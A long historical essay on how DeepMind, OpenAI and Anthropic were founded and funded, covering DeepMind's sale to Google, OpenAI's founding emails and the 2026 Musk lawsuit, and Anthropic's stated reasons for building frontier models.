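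LittleSis also lists Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk, the investor Scott Banister and the venture firm Horizons Ventures among DeepMind's owners. Tallinn co-founded Skype and became a major donor to AI safety research. When a LessWrong post, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, suggested that he had invested earlier than he did, he replied that he had missed the first round, invested in the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company.

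### The sale to Google

The early investors lost patience. Thiel had liked DeepMind partly because almost nobody else believed in it, but by late 2012 he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. His partners wanted to know what the product was. According to Mallaby, Hassabis replied that general AI would be the biggest invention in human history, so it was absurd to ask about a product.

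Hassabis had met Musk in 2012, through their shared connection to Thiel. Musk told him that SpaceX, his rocket company, was the most important project in science, because people could go to Mars if something went wrong on Earth. Hassabis replied that if his AI wanted to follow them, it would build its own rocket. After a long silence, Musk said he thought he wanted to do AI too.

The anecdote has probably been embellished, but it shows why it is difficult to recruit allies by explaining the danger. To frighten Musk, Hassabis had to convince him that AI would be enormously powerful, which is also a reason to want one's own. Musk invested in DeepMind and later tried to buy it. He also boasted about his investment to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, which may have helped prompt Google's offer.

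Google was already interested, partly because Page's father had been an academic who worked on early AI. To hurry Google along, Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. Zuckerberg said AI was amazing and promised to make it central to his company. Hassabis then brought up augmented reality and 3D printing, and Zuckerberg was just as enthusiastic about them. Hassabis decided that Zuckerberg didn't understand how much more important AI was. He turned Facebook down even though it had offered more money than Google, which is some evidence that he cared about more than the price.

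Hassabis turned Musk down because Musk had no serious computing power at the time. Google had it, and bought DeepMind in early 2014 for £400 million (about $658 million), roughly 165 times the company's value on Thiel's terms. Hassabis wasn't enthusiastic about joining a large corporation, but he disliked raising money and wanted to get back to research.

Mallaby rejects the common complaint that Hassabis sold too early. He told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that DeepMind needed too much capital to remain independent, and that Google later put nearly a billion dollars a year into its research in London. OpenAI and Anthropic later raised very large sums without selling themselves outright, but by then investors had seen far more of what AI could do. Early strategists had imagined a small team building AGI, but the sale shows that such a team ran out of money well before reaching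 it.

### The safety board that met once

Hassabis tried to keep some control over how Google would use the technology. As a condition of the sale, he wanted an independent safety board, rather than a profit-driven corporate board, to have the final say on releasing AI. Google agreed at first.

The board met once, in 2015, at SpaceX. Musk chaired the meeting, and the others there included Suleyman, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and Eric Schmidt of Google. Suleyman argued that people who lost their work to AI would come after its makers with pitchforks. Schmidt answered that Suleyman didn't understand economic history, because new jobs appear when old ones go.

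Later that year Musk helped found OpenAI, with support from Hoffman. Hassabis believed that they had double-crossed him by accepting an invitation he made in good faith, listening to DeepMind's plans, and using what they heard to set up a rival. Mallaby writes that, for people who hoped one laboratory would build AGI for everyone, the founding of OpenAI was like the serpent's arrival in Eden.

This is Hassabis's side of the story. Mallaby spent more than thirty hours with him and interviewed about a hundred other people, including some who had worked with Sam Altman, OpenAI's other main founder, but he never spoke to Altman. He told Mounk that Hassabis was "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field." A reviewer for The Wire, an Indian news site, found the book's portrait of Altman less nuanced than that of Hassabis, and noted that Suleyman's account of why he left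 DeepMind differs sharply from Mallaby's.

The meeting can hardly have been decisive, even if Hassabis was right about how Musk and Hoffman behaved. Musk had wanted his own AI company since at least his failed bid for DeepMind, and had been denouncing Hassabis as an evil genius ever since, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. He lacked researchers and computers, and could not have got either from a presentation. He may have learned from the meeting how far ahead DeepMind was, and so how urgently a rival would have to start.

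The board still shows why the secrecy in MIRI's 2017 strategy would be hard to relax. A laboratory that invites outsiders to check that it is being careful reveals its plans to the sort of people with the money and interest to compete with it. Hassabis could have chosen overseers with no stake in AI, such as judges or retired scientists, but he would not have gained the support of the people most able to start another laboratory.

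### Three years of talks with Google

After the meeting, DeepMind's founders looked for another way to limit Google's control. The resulting negotiations, code-named Project Mario, lasted three years, and Mallaby obtained leaked documents about them. DeepMind wanted outside figures to have real authority over its technology, and at times wanted to separate from Google altogether. Suleyman pressed hardest for an ethics and safety board. Around 2017 there was also considerable tension between Hassabis and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who seemed to Hassabis to underestimate what AI would become.

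The talks failed because, in Mallaby's account, a profit-making company was unwilling to give independent outsiders a say over technology it owned. DeepMind was also in a weak position to insist. Its bargaining power was greatest in 2013, when several rich men were competing to buy it, and after the sale it depended on Google for money and computers. Its researchers could have threatened to resign, but they would have needed another sponsor willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year and accept the conditions that Google had refused.

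The evidence for this episode is better than for the SpaceX meeting because it includes documents written at the time. The episode also doesn't flatter Hassabis much. He was unhappy that Mallaby devoted a whole chapter to it, which makes it less likely that he supplied the story to make himself look good.

An independent board might have reassured people who feared Google, but it is unclear how many rivals it would have prevented. Musk founded another laboratory even though he had chaired the first version of the board and might have gained a say over the most advanced AI laboratory in the world.

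### What would have had to go right

For one laboratory to build AGI alone, its investors had to wait many years without a product, and the best researchers had to be willing to work on one team. The laboratory also had to keep its progress quiet enough that others did not rush to compete, and the people who could afford to start a rival had to trust whoever was in charge.

Thiel's firm had stopped funding DeepMind by late 2012, before anyone had founded a competing laboratory in the name of safety. DeepMind kept its lead, and its sale to Google gave it more computing power than it could have bought itself. But the sale also put the laboratory inside a large corporation, and OpenAI's founders then presented their project as a more virtuous alternative to a profit-making Google. Losing its patient investors therefore made it harder for DeepMind to keep outsiders' trust.

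Researchers never gathered in one place either. Google, which owned DeepMind, had a second AI group in California called Google Brain. The two teams competed and disliked each other, and Google kept them separate for nine years, merging them only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. When OpenAI recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading researcher at Google, in 2015, people at Google tried hard to keep him but failed. Good researchers could choose between employers, and could reasonably prefer one with more appealing aims or more room for their own ideas.

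DeepMind made little attempt at secrecy. In 2016 it held a match in South Korea between its Go program, AlphaGo, and one of the world's best players, with a million-dollar prize and as much press coverage as it could attract. It wanted more publicity than the 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue had received, and largely succeeded. Seeking publicity made sense for a company that wanted recognition and had to justify its budget, but it conflicted with any hope that nobody else would take up AI. By then, though, OpenAI already existed and the chance to go unnoticed had mostly passed.

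People who worked with Hassabis trusted him deeply. Colleagues at Elixir had called him "the Jedi" because he could look them in the eye and make them believe almost anything. But employees who don't trust the head of a laboratory can leave, while everyone outside has to live with what it builds. Under a plan for one laboratory, all of those outsiders, including people as rich and ambitious as Musk, would have to let somebody else make the most important decisions in history. Hassabis seems to have been sincere about safety, but that did not settle the matter for Musk, and probably nobody else's sincerity would have either.

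Money therefore ran out first, but the loss of trust did more damage to the plan. Although DeepMind could find another source of money, it could not undo the founding of a second laboratory. The founders of that laboratory thought they should be the ones to build safe AI, and could give much the same reasons Hassabis had given.

### Seven years in front

Mallaby says that when OpenAI was founded in 2015, DeepMind was well ahead and its leaders were not very worried, and that this did not change until the release of ChatGPT. This makes it harder to date the failure of the plan for a single laboratory. DeepMind was no longer the only laboratory of its kind after 2015, but for about seven more years Hassabis kept much of the freedom that a single leading project was supposed to have.

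Hassabis used it most famously on proteins. DeepMind spent four years on a system to predict the shapes proteins fold into. After two years its system was the best in the world, and the head of the team suggested declaring victory and moving on. But Hassabis wanted predictions accurate enough to help people design medicines. He listened to his scientists argue, judged from the number of new ideas that the problem was not hopeless, and put somebody else in charge. The team succeeded in 2020, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper later won a share of a Nobel Prize for the work.

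A company with a close rival in general AI would have found it harder to spend those years on biology. The episode is good evidence that a comfortable lead gives a laboratory time, but weaker evidence that the laboratory would use that time to make AGI safe, since Hassabis chose a major scientific problem that he already wanted to solve.

The freedom ended quickly when ChatGPT came out. A few weeks earlier, in November 2022, Hassabis was still urging caution in an interview with *TIME*. He compared some people in the field to experimentalists who "don’t realize they’re holding dangerous material," as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. After the release, Hassabis told Mallaby that this was war and that his competitors had parked their tanks on his lawn. Hidden Forces' *The God Machine*, a podcast interview with Mallaby, treats ChatGPT as the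 event that ended any remaining hope that one safety-minded laboratory would develop AGI for humanity.

Mallaby told Faster, Please! that individuals had a lot of influence over the course of AI until 2022, when the race between laboratories became the main influence. Demis Hassabis ran DeepMind both before and after that change and had the same worries throughout, so his character cannot explain why the company's behaviour changed. He could be patient while no competitor was close behind.

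### A CERN for AI

Hassabis still prefers cooperation to competition, at least in principle. Mallaby told Mounk in 2026 that Hassabis had long called for an international AI body like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many governments fund. Mallaby said this body would set AI policy and leave national governments to enforce it, or perhaps enforce the policy itself.

That description is closer to a regulator than to the real CERN, which builds and runs particle accelerators. A joint laboratory would revive much of Hassabis's original idea of putting the best scientists on one team, but with public money instead of impatient investors and several governments instead of one trusted founder. It would be much harder to set up now than in 2010, because companies already employ the researchers and own the computers it needs, and would have to give them up. A regulator would leave those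 companies in place and try to make them compete more safely. This is a more modest plan, but it would still need China's agreement, and Mallaby doubted that the United States would pursue a regulator before it had a new president.

In June 2026 an interviewer at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) asked Hassabis what had gone according to plan since he started DeepMind and what had not. He began by saying that the broad arcs had gone "unbelievably well, perhaps," which is fair on the science. But he also said that AI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history. He worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation nimble enough to keep up with them.

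## OpenAI: a counterweight to Google that became its rival

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders included Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever, the programmer Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. They wanted to keep any single company or person from controlling AGI.

The founders' reasoning is unusually well documented because Musk later sued OpenAI and much of their private correspondence became public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which habryka compiled for LessWrong, contains much of it. The emails are good evidence of what the founders told one another at the time, but lawyers and OpenAI chose which ones to release. One reader of the collection also remarked that powerful people save delicate conversations for the phone.

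### Someone other than Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He asked whether Y Combinator should start a Manhattan Project for AI, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world and the researchers would be paid like the staff of a successful start-up. Hassabis had earlier compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project.

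A month later Altman made a more definite proposal. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he thought was the safest version of the future. A foundation would own the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Altman also suggested delaying a public letter about regulating AI until the laboratory was under way. Musk agreed to all of it.

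Altman, like Hassabis, planned for one project to win the race. He differed mainly in who he thought should be in charge and in promising to distribute the power afterward.

Like any new competitor, OpenAI risked pushing its rival to move faster. In the published emails from 2015, the founders discuss pay, publicity and board seats, but nobody asks how Google would react.

On the morning of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that Google's DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI a massive counteroffer, and he proposed raising their pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Brockman later wrote that the founding team got an extra $100,000 each the day after the launch. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding, because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever other donors didn't.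 The nonprofit raised far less. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI said it received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Musk distrusted Google partly because he had fallen out with Larry Page over AI safety. Page had called him a "speciesist". Some LessWrong readers of the emails wondered whether a more careful conversation with Page would have kept Musk from funding a competitor. Another reader thought Musk would have found some other reason to do so, because very ambitious people tend to start their own projects rather than improve somebody else's. The second view seems more likely, since Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind.

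### Openness as a safeguard

One way to avoid the danger of a single winner was to give the technology to everyone. In his draft of the launch announcement, Musk wrote of spreading AI "as broadly as possible" so that its power would not be too concentrated. In answers he prepared for *Wired* in March 2016, Brockman wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

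Three weeks after the launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted sent Musk *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, and warned that OpenAI's approach might make the world more dangerous. Sutskever summarised the essay for his colleagues as arguing that, if takeoff is very fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, a laboratory that publishes everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build unsafe AI.

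Sutskever agreed, and replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the results. He thought it was fine not to share the science, although sharing it was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered "Yup."

The founders had therefore agreed, before OpenAI was a month old, that they would eventually give up openness. They didn't entirely hide this, since Brockman warned in his answers for *Wired* that giving away all the research might not be best in the longer term. But openness was the part of the plan that outsiders could check. Without it, they had to trust OpenAI to share the benefits after it had built AGI, much as they would have had to trust Google.

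By January 2018 there was also a commercial argument against openness. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had gone to work for Musk at Tesla, pointed out that a competitor can copy a published algorithm almost immediately. Algorithms also achieve little without a lot of computing power, so a small laboratory that publishes its work may be doing free research for Google. Robin Hanson had expected leaks to keep competitors level. If Karpathy was right, leaks do that only among competitors with similar computing power, and otherwise they help the biggest one.

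### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

People who worried about AI also tried to guide the leading projects from inside. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a funder with a programme on global catastrophic risks, recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member.

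Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best combined an explicit aim of building transformative AI with top researchers and work at the frontier. It thought OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk, if such AI arrived within 20 years. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement between them.

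OpenAI's grant was large by the standards of the field, eight times as much as MIRI's. MIRI received $3.75 million over three years that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) records just under $2 million for Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

Hoffman wrote at the time, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, that Open Philanthropy was buying a board seat. He thought OpenAI was probably not working on problems relevant to superintelligence, and that by presenting ordinary AI research as a route to safety, it would draw attention and money away from groups that were, such as MIRI. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

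There is a little evidence of what the seat achieved. In September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were considering a for-profit company, Altman reported that the idea had irked Karnofsky, who might give substantially more if OpenAI remained a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. Eighteen months later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm anyway, with Karnofsky still on the board. He may have improved the arm's design or OpenAI's safety work in ways that the emails don't show. But a funder whose influence depends on giving $10 million a year loses much of that influence once the laboratory needs billions.

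### Who would control the company

Sutskever explained to Musk in June 2017 why the costs were rising. A large cluster of computers once let a laboratory run more experiments, but not run a single big one faster, so university researchers could compete with Google. Then engineers learned to use hundreds of chips on one experiment, and a laboratory needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger to stay competitive.

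In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000. He thought that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI has since said it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars.

Sutskever said that to be in the business of building safe AGI, OpenAI had to have the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage." One possibility was exclusive access to the chips of a start-up called Cerebras, which he believed would put OpenAI far ahead of the competition. Nineteen months after its launch as a safeguard against concentrated power, OpenAI was looking for a way to keep the best chips to itself. A laboratory that falls behind has little say in what happens, which gave OpenAI a reason to seek this advantage but unfortunately gave every other laboratory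 the same reason.

That July Musk also circulated a news article about China's AI ambitions and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a three-stage plan: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit company that also made hardware, and finally a government project, with question marks for the date.

The founders spent August and September arguing about who would own the for-profit company. Brockman understood that Musk would not negotiate on his demand for 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control," but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board that would grow to about 16 members and give him a quarter of the influence, which he called the minimum he was comfortable with.

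On 20 September Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email on behalf of himself and Brockman. They had realised that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to absolute control over AGI. Musk said he didn't want that, but the negotiations had shown them how much control mattered to him. He had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also told them he hated being a chief executive. Being able to leave didn't reassure them either, because a company on course for AGI would be much more important than any individual.

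Like Musk, they were afraid that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They therefore argued that it would be a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to.

The emails contain little evidence against Hassabis. In February 2016 Musk complained that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy," but he didn't explain where he got this idea. LessWrong readers who asked received only guesses, one of which was that it came from Hassabis having been a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards betrayal. The argument doesn't depend on Hassabis being a bad man, because anyone who runs the only successful project could decide to keep control of it. That is why Sutskever and Brockman could so easily turn the argument on Musk. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive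 was so important to him, and whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

### Billions a year

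The nonprofit still needed money. In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google." Karpathy suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research, and Musk agreed that it had no other hope of matching Google.

Brockman wanted OpenAI to expand instead. He called the moral high ground its biggest tool, and thought OpenAI could keep it by trying its best to remain a nonprofit and refusing to destroy the world in a close race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. In the same email he proposed developing custom chips, building a massive data centre and increasing staff from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 at the end of 2020. He may well have meant all of it, but donors were unlikely to pay for an organisation that large.

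Musk left the board in February. OpenAI later said, in a post quoted by Entrepreneur, that he had put its chance of success at zero and planned to build a competitor within Tesla. In December 2018 he wrote to the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He added that humanity's future was unfortunately in the hands of "Demis", a name that OpenAI removed when it published the email but that appears in the trial exhibits collected by Tech Emails.

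Musk was right about how much money OpenAI would need, though wrong about its chances. In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the control of the nonprofit's board. The company's first investors could receive at most 100 times what they invested, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only directors with no financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, but that was the case the founders cared about.

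Microsoft was the most important investor. It first dealt with OpenAI in 2016, offering $60 million worth of computing for $10 million. It hoped to speed up deep learning on Azure, its cloud service, attract a new generation of developers and get some publicity. Musk said the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped a requirement that OpenAI promote Microsoft products. By March 2018 four or five large companies were interested in investing for a capped return. Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about OpenAI, wrote that they seemed willing "just for access reasons", which suggests they cared more about access to the technology than about profit.

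Microsoft was also afraid of falling behind Google. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, emailed the chief executive that the company was several years behind its competitors in the scale of its machine learning. The following month Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI was meant to be a counterweight to Google but had been renting computers from it, and Altman had been arranging since December 2018 to move that computing to Microsoft.

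### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI published a charter in April 2018 that included an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions.

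The idea is good in principle. A leader whose nearest rival has joined it has less reason to cut corners, and it gains the rival's staff and computers. This would produce the long lead that MIRI thought a careful project needed, without anyone having to attack anyone else's hardware.

But OpenAI didn't say who would judge whether the conditions were met. It said only that it would work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, so the decision would presumably fall to its own leaders. They would have to conclude that a competitor was careful, shared their values and was about to beat them. In 2018 the obvious candidate was DeepMind, and they had started OpenAI because they didn't trust the people who controlled DeepMind.

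The trigger is also hard to apply in a close race. If one laboratory has a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, another a few months behind will probably think its own chances are similar, and each can believe that the other should give way. The promise would be easiest to keep when one project was far ahead and the follower had little to lose. Elsewhere in the charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy would not be enough, so it was committed to competing hard until the trigger was met.

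OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause, though it continued to cite it. In its 2019 draft announcement of the for-profit company, it said it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if its investors got nothing. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* in 2023, it mentioned the clause as one way its structure encouraged a good outcome.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that left out the promise (Euronews, 2026). The charter was still on its website in June, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the promise, but it would be unwise to rely on it. Its mission statement had also changed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) noted that the word "safely" had gone, and *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found no mention of safety in the 2024 version.

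Altman still feared a single winner, much as he had in 2015. In the same month he wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody had the ring. In 2018, however, OpenAI had also been willing to let someone else build AGI first.

### ChatGPT and xAI

In October 2022 Musk texted Altman that he was disturbed to see OpenAI valued at $20 billion, and called it "a bait and switch." Altman agreed that it felt bad but said OpenAI had needed too much capital to keep its old structure. He offered Musk shares, which Musk had turned down before.

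Five weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that gained a million users in five days. According to Mallaby, a false rumour about Anthropic, a competitor started by people who had left OpenAI in 2020, hastened the release. Mallaby never interviewed Altman, so the story deserves some caution. If it is true, a mistaken belief about another laboratory led OpenAI to bring forward the product that set off the commercial race. The more secretive competitors are, the more often they will make such mistakes about one another.

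In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In July he announced his own laboratory, xAI. A pause would have given a new company time to catch up, so people understandably doubted his motives. But he could have been sincere both times. He may have wanted everyone to stop, expected that they wouldn't, and preferred having a laboratory to leaving AGI to people he distrusted. Altman had reasoned similarly in his first email to Musk.

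Musk had invested in DeepMind, co-founded OpenAI and started xAI, each time with the dangers of AI in mind. By 2026 he thought he had sped up AI development.

### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August (Fortune, 2025). He claimed that he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. He wanted the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Altman and Brockman, and undo the company's restructuring.

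The case came to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) describes hundreds of pages of private messages, notes and diaries entered into evidence, including Brockman's diaries and texts in which Musk and Mark Zuckerberg discussed trying to buy OpenAI together. The trial also showed how much the founders had been thinking about Google, and that they had once considered raising money with a cryptocurrency.

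The correspondence fits poorly with Musk's account of his conditions, because he had agreed in January 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science and had tried in 2017 to get a majority stake in a for-profit version. It is also awkward for OpenAI, whose founders had recruited staff and donors by presenting it as a nonprofit with no obligation to make money.

On 18 May, after about 90 minutes, the nine jurors found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to weigh any of this. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk argued that he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023, but the jury found that he had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021.

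They had good reason for not believing him. Musk told the court, "I was a fool," and said he had given the others free funding to create a start-up. He had used nearly the same words in his angry email of September 2017. Altman had also sent him the announcement of the for-profit company in advance, and when the news came out, Musk asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in it.

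The jury's verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" in a post quoted by CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He was right that the court had not decided whether OpenAI betrayed its founding mission. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that under the verdict form, jurors were not to consider that question if they found the claims late.

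Musk promised to appeal. Other parts of the case are unfinished, so he first asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. As of August 2026, she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's commentary. An appeal that the press reported in July belongs to a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

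In July Judge Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse Musk of harassment. Musk and xAI are also still pursuing antitrust claims that OpenAI and Microsoft have shut out competitors through exclusive deals over technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubts about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI.

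## Anthropic: safety researchers found another competitor

A group of people who had just left OpenAI founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, in 2021. Like OpenAI's founders, they thought a leading laboratory was in the wrong hands and set up a new one. But they argued that a careful company could make AI safer while competing in a race, even without winning it, and they did not assume that one project would decide the future.

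### Getting ahead in order to wait

Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, began as a biologist. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls moving into AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up medicine. At OpenAI he led research on teaching AI systems what people want. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano and others published a method in which people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to do more of what they prefer. In one test, a simulated figure learned to do backflips.

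Amodei wanted to try the method on a system that could discuss human values, which required a much better language model. His colleague Alec Radford had built a small one, GPT-1, and the two worked together to build larger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. According to Karen Hao, a journalist who wrote a book about OpenAI, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when most researchers thought a few dozen was a lot. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps.

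OpenAI had already warned that models like GPT-2 could be dangerous. Amodei concluded that OpenAI should build bigger ones as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it would have time to make them safe before anyone caught up. This was the single-project strategy on a small scale, and it failed because the people who built the lead did not control it, which had nothing to do with takeoff speed. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers as a commercial product, and Amodei apparently felt that Sam Altman had misled him. He and others complained to board members that Altman had let them argue about the release and Microsoft's investment after he had already made up his mind.

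Hao thinks the split was about power as well as safety, because Amodei also wanted to develop AI according to his own values. One of the people who left with him told her that they were "on a clock". Their own research suggested that training a leading model would keep getting more expensive, so although they were worried about a race, they hurried to start a competitor while they could still afford to.

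Much of Anthropic's early money came from people who worried about AI, several of whom had been involved with the earlier laboratories. Jaan Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind, led a first round of $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whom Altman had once suggested as one of five people to decide how to use OpenAI's AGI, also invested, as did Eric Schmidt, who had attended the only meeting of DeepMind's safety board. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who donated large sums to efforts to reduce catastrophic risks, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. People in the AI safety community also encouraged engineers to apply for jobs at Anthropic. Later funding rounds depended on ordinary investors and large technology companies, and Amazon alone invested $8 billion.

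### The argument for building frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the fullest early statement of why the company exists. Anthropic expected AI to improve quickly because the computing power used for the largest models had been growing about tenfold a year. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. It also warned that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well, and that competition might lead companies or countries to use untrustworthy ones.

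Anthropic concluded that safety researchers had to work on the most capable models. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, don't work on small models, and researchers need to see how well each method works as models grow. If large models are very dangerous, experiments on small ones are unlikely to prove it.

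This is a good argument for giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but a weaker one for starting a company that builds them. Anthropic responded in a footnote that using another developer's model through an ordinary customer interface is not enough, because researchers need to look inside the model and retrain it. A developer could let outsiders do that, and in 2026 Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, outsiders whose access resembles an employee's. But such access depends on the developer's goodwill, and Anthropic's founders had reason not to rely on that because they had just lost an argument with Altman.

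Anthropic also admitted that the plan could backfire. Safety research might speed up the development of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier. Anthropic called this a balancing act but did not say how anyone would know if it had struck the wrong balance.

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard AI safety would be. It expected to matter little if existing methods were nearly good enough, and to be most useful if the problem was hard but soluble. If the problem was essentially insoluble, its job would be to collect the evidence, warn others and help the world stop AI development. It promised to treat this last case as possible until it had enough evidence against it.

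Anthropic would thus have to be willing to prove that its own product should not exist. In *Anthropic*, notes on the essay, Matuschak complained that it never discussed incentives. The notes argued that the founders, funders and employees would face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that if Anthropic expected to resist, it needed to explain how. Matuschak also found nothing in the essay about how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

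Amodei has since answered the second complaint with what he calls the "Race to the Top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some good candidates choose it over its rivals for that reason, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the press. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring, but the mechanism is believable because every frontier laboratory is competing for the same few people.

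He also said explicitly that this does not mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic therefore needed only to be close enough to the front for good researchers to want to work there and for competitors to notice what it did, without a decisive strategic advantage, pivotal act or secret lead of several years. That is far easier to achieve than the conditions on MIRI's 2017 list. But staying near the front costs more each year, and donors who worried about AI could not pay for it indefinitely.

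### From holding Claude back to leading the field

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because the company did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following year, explaining that the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

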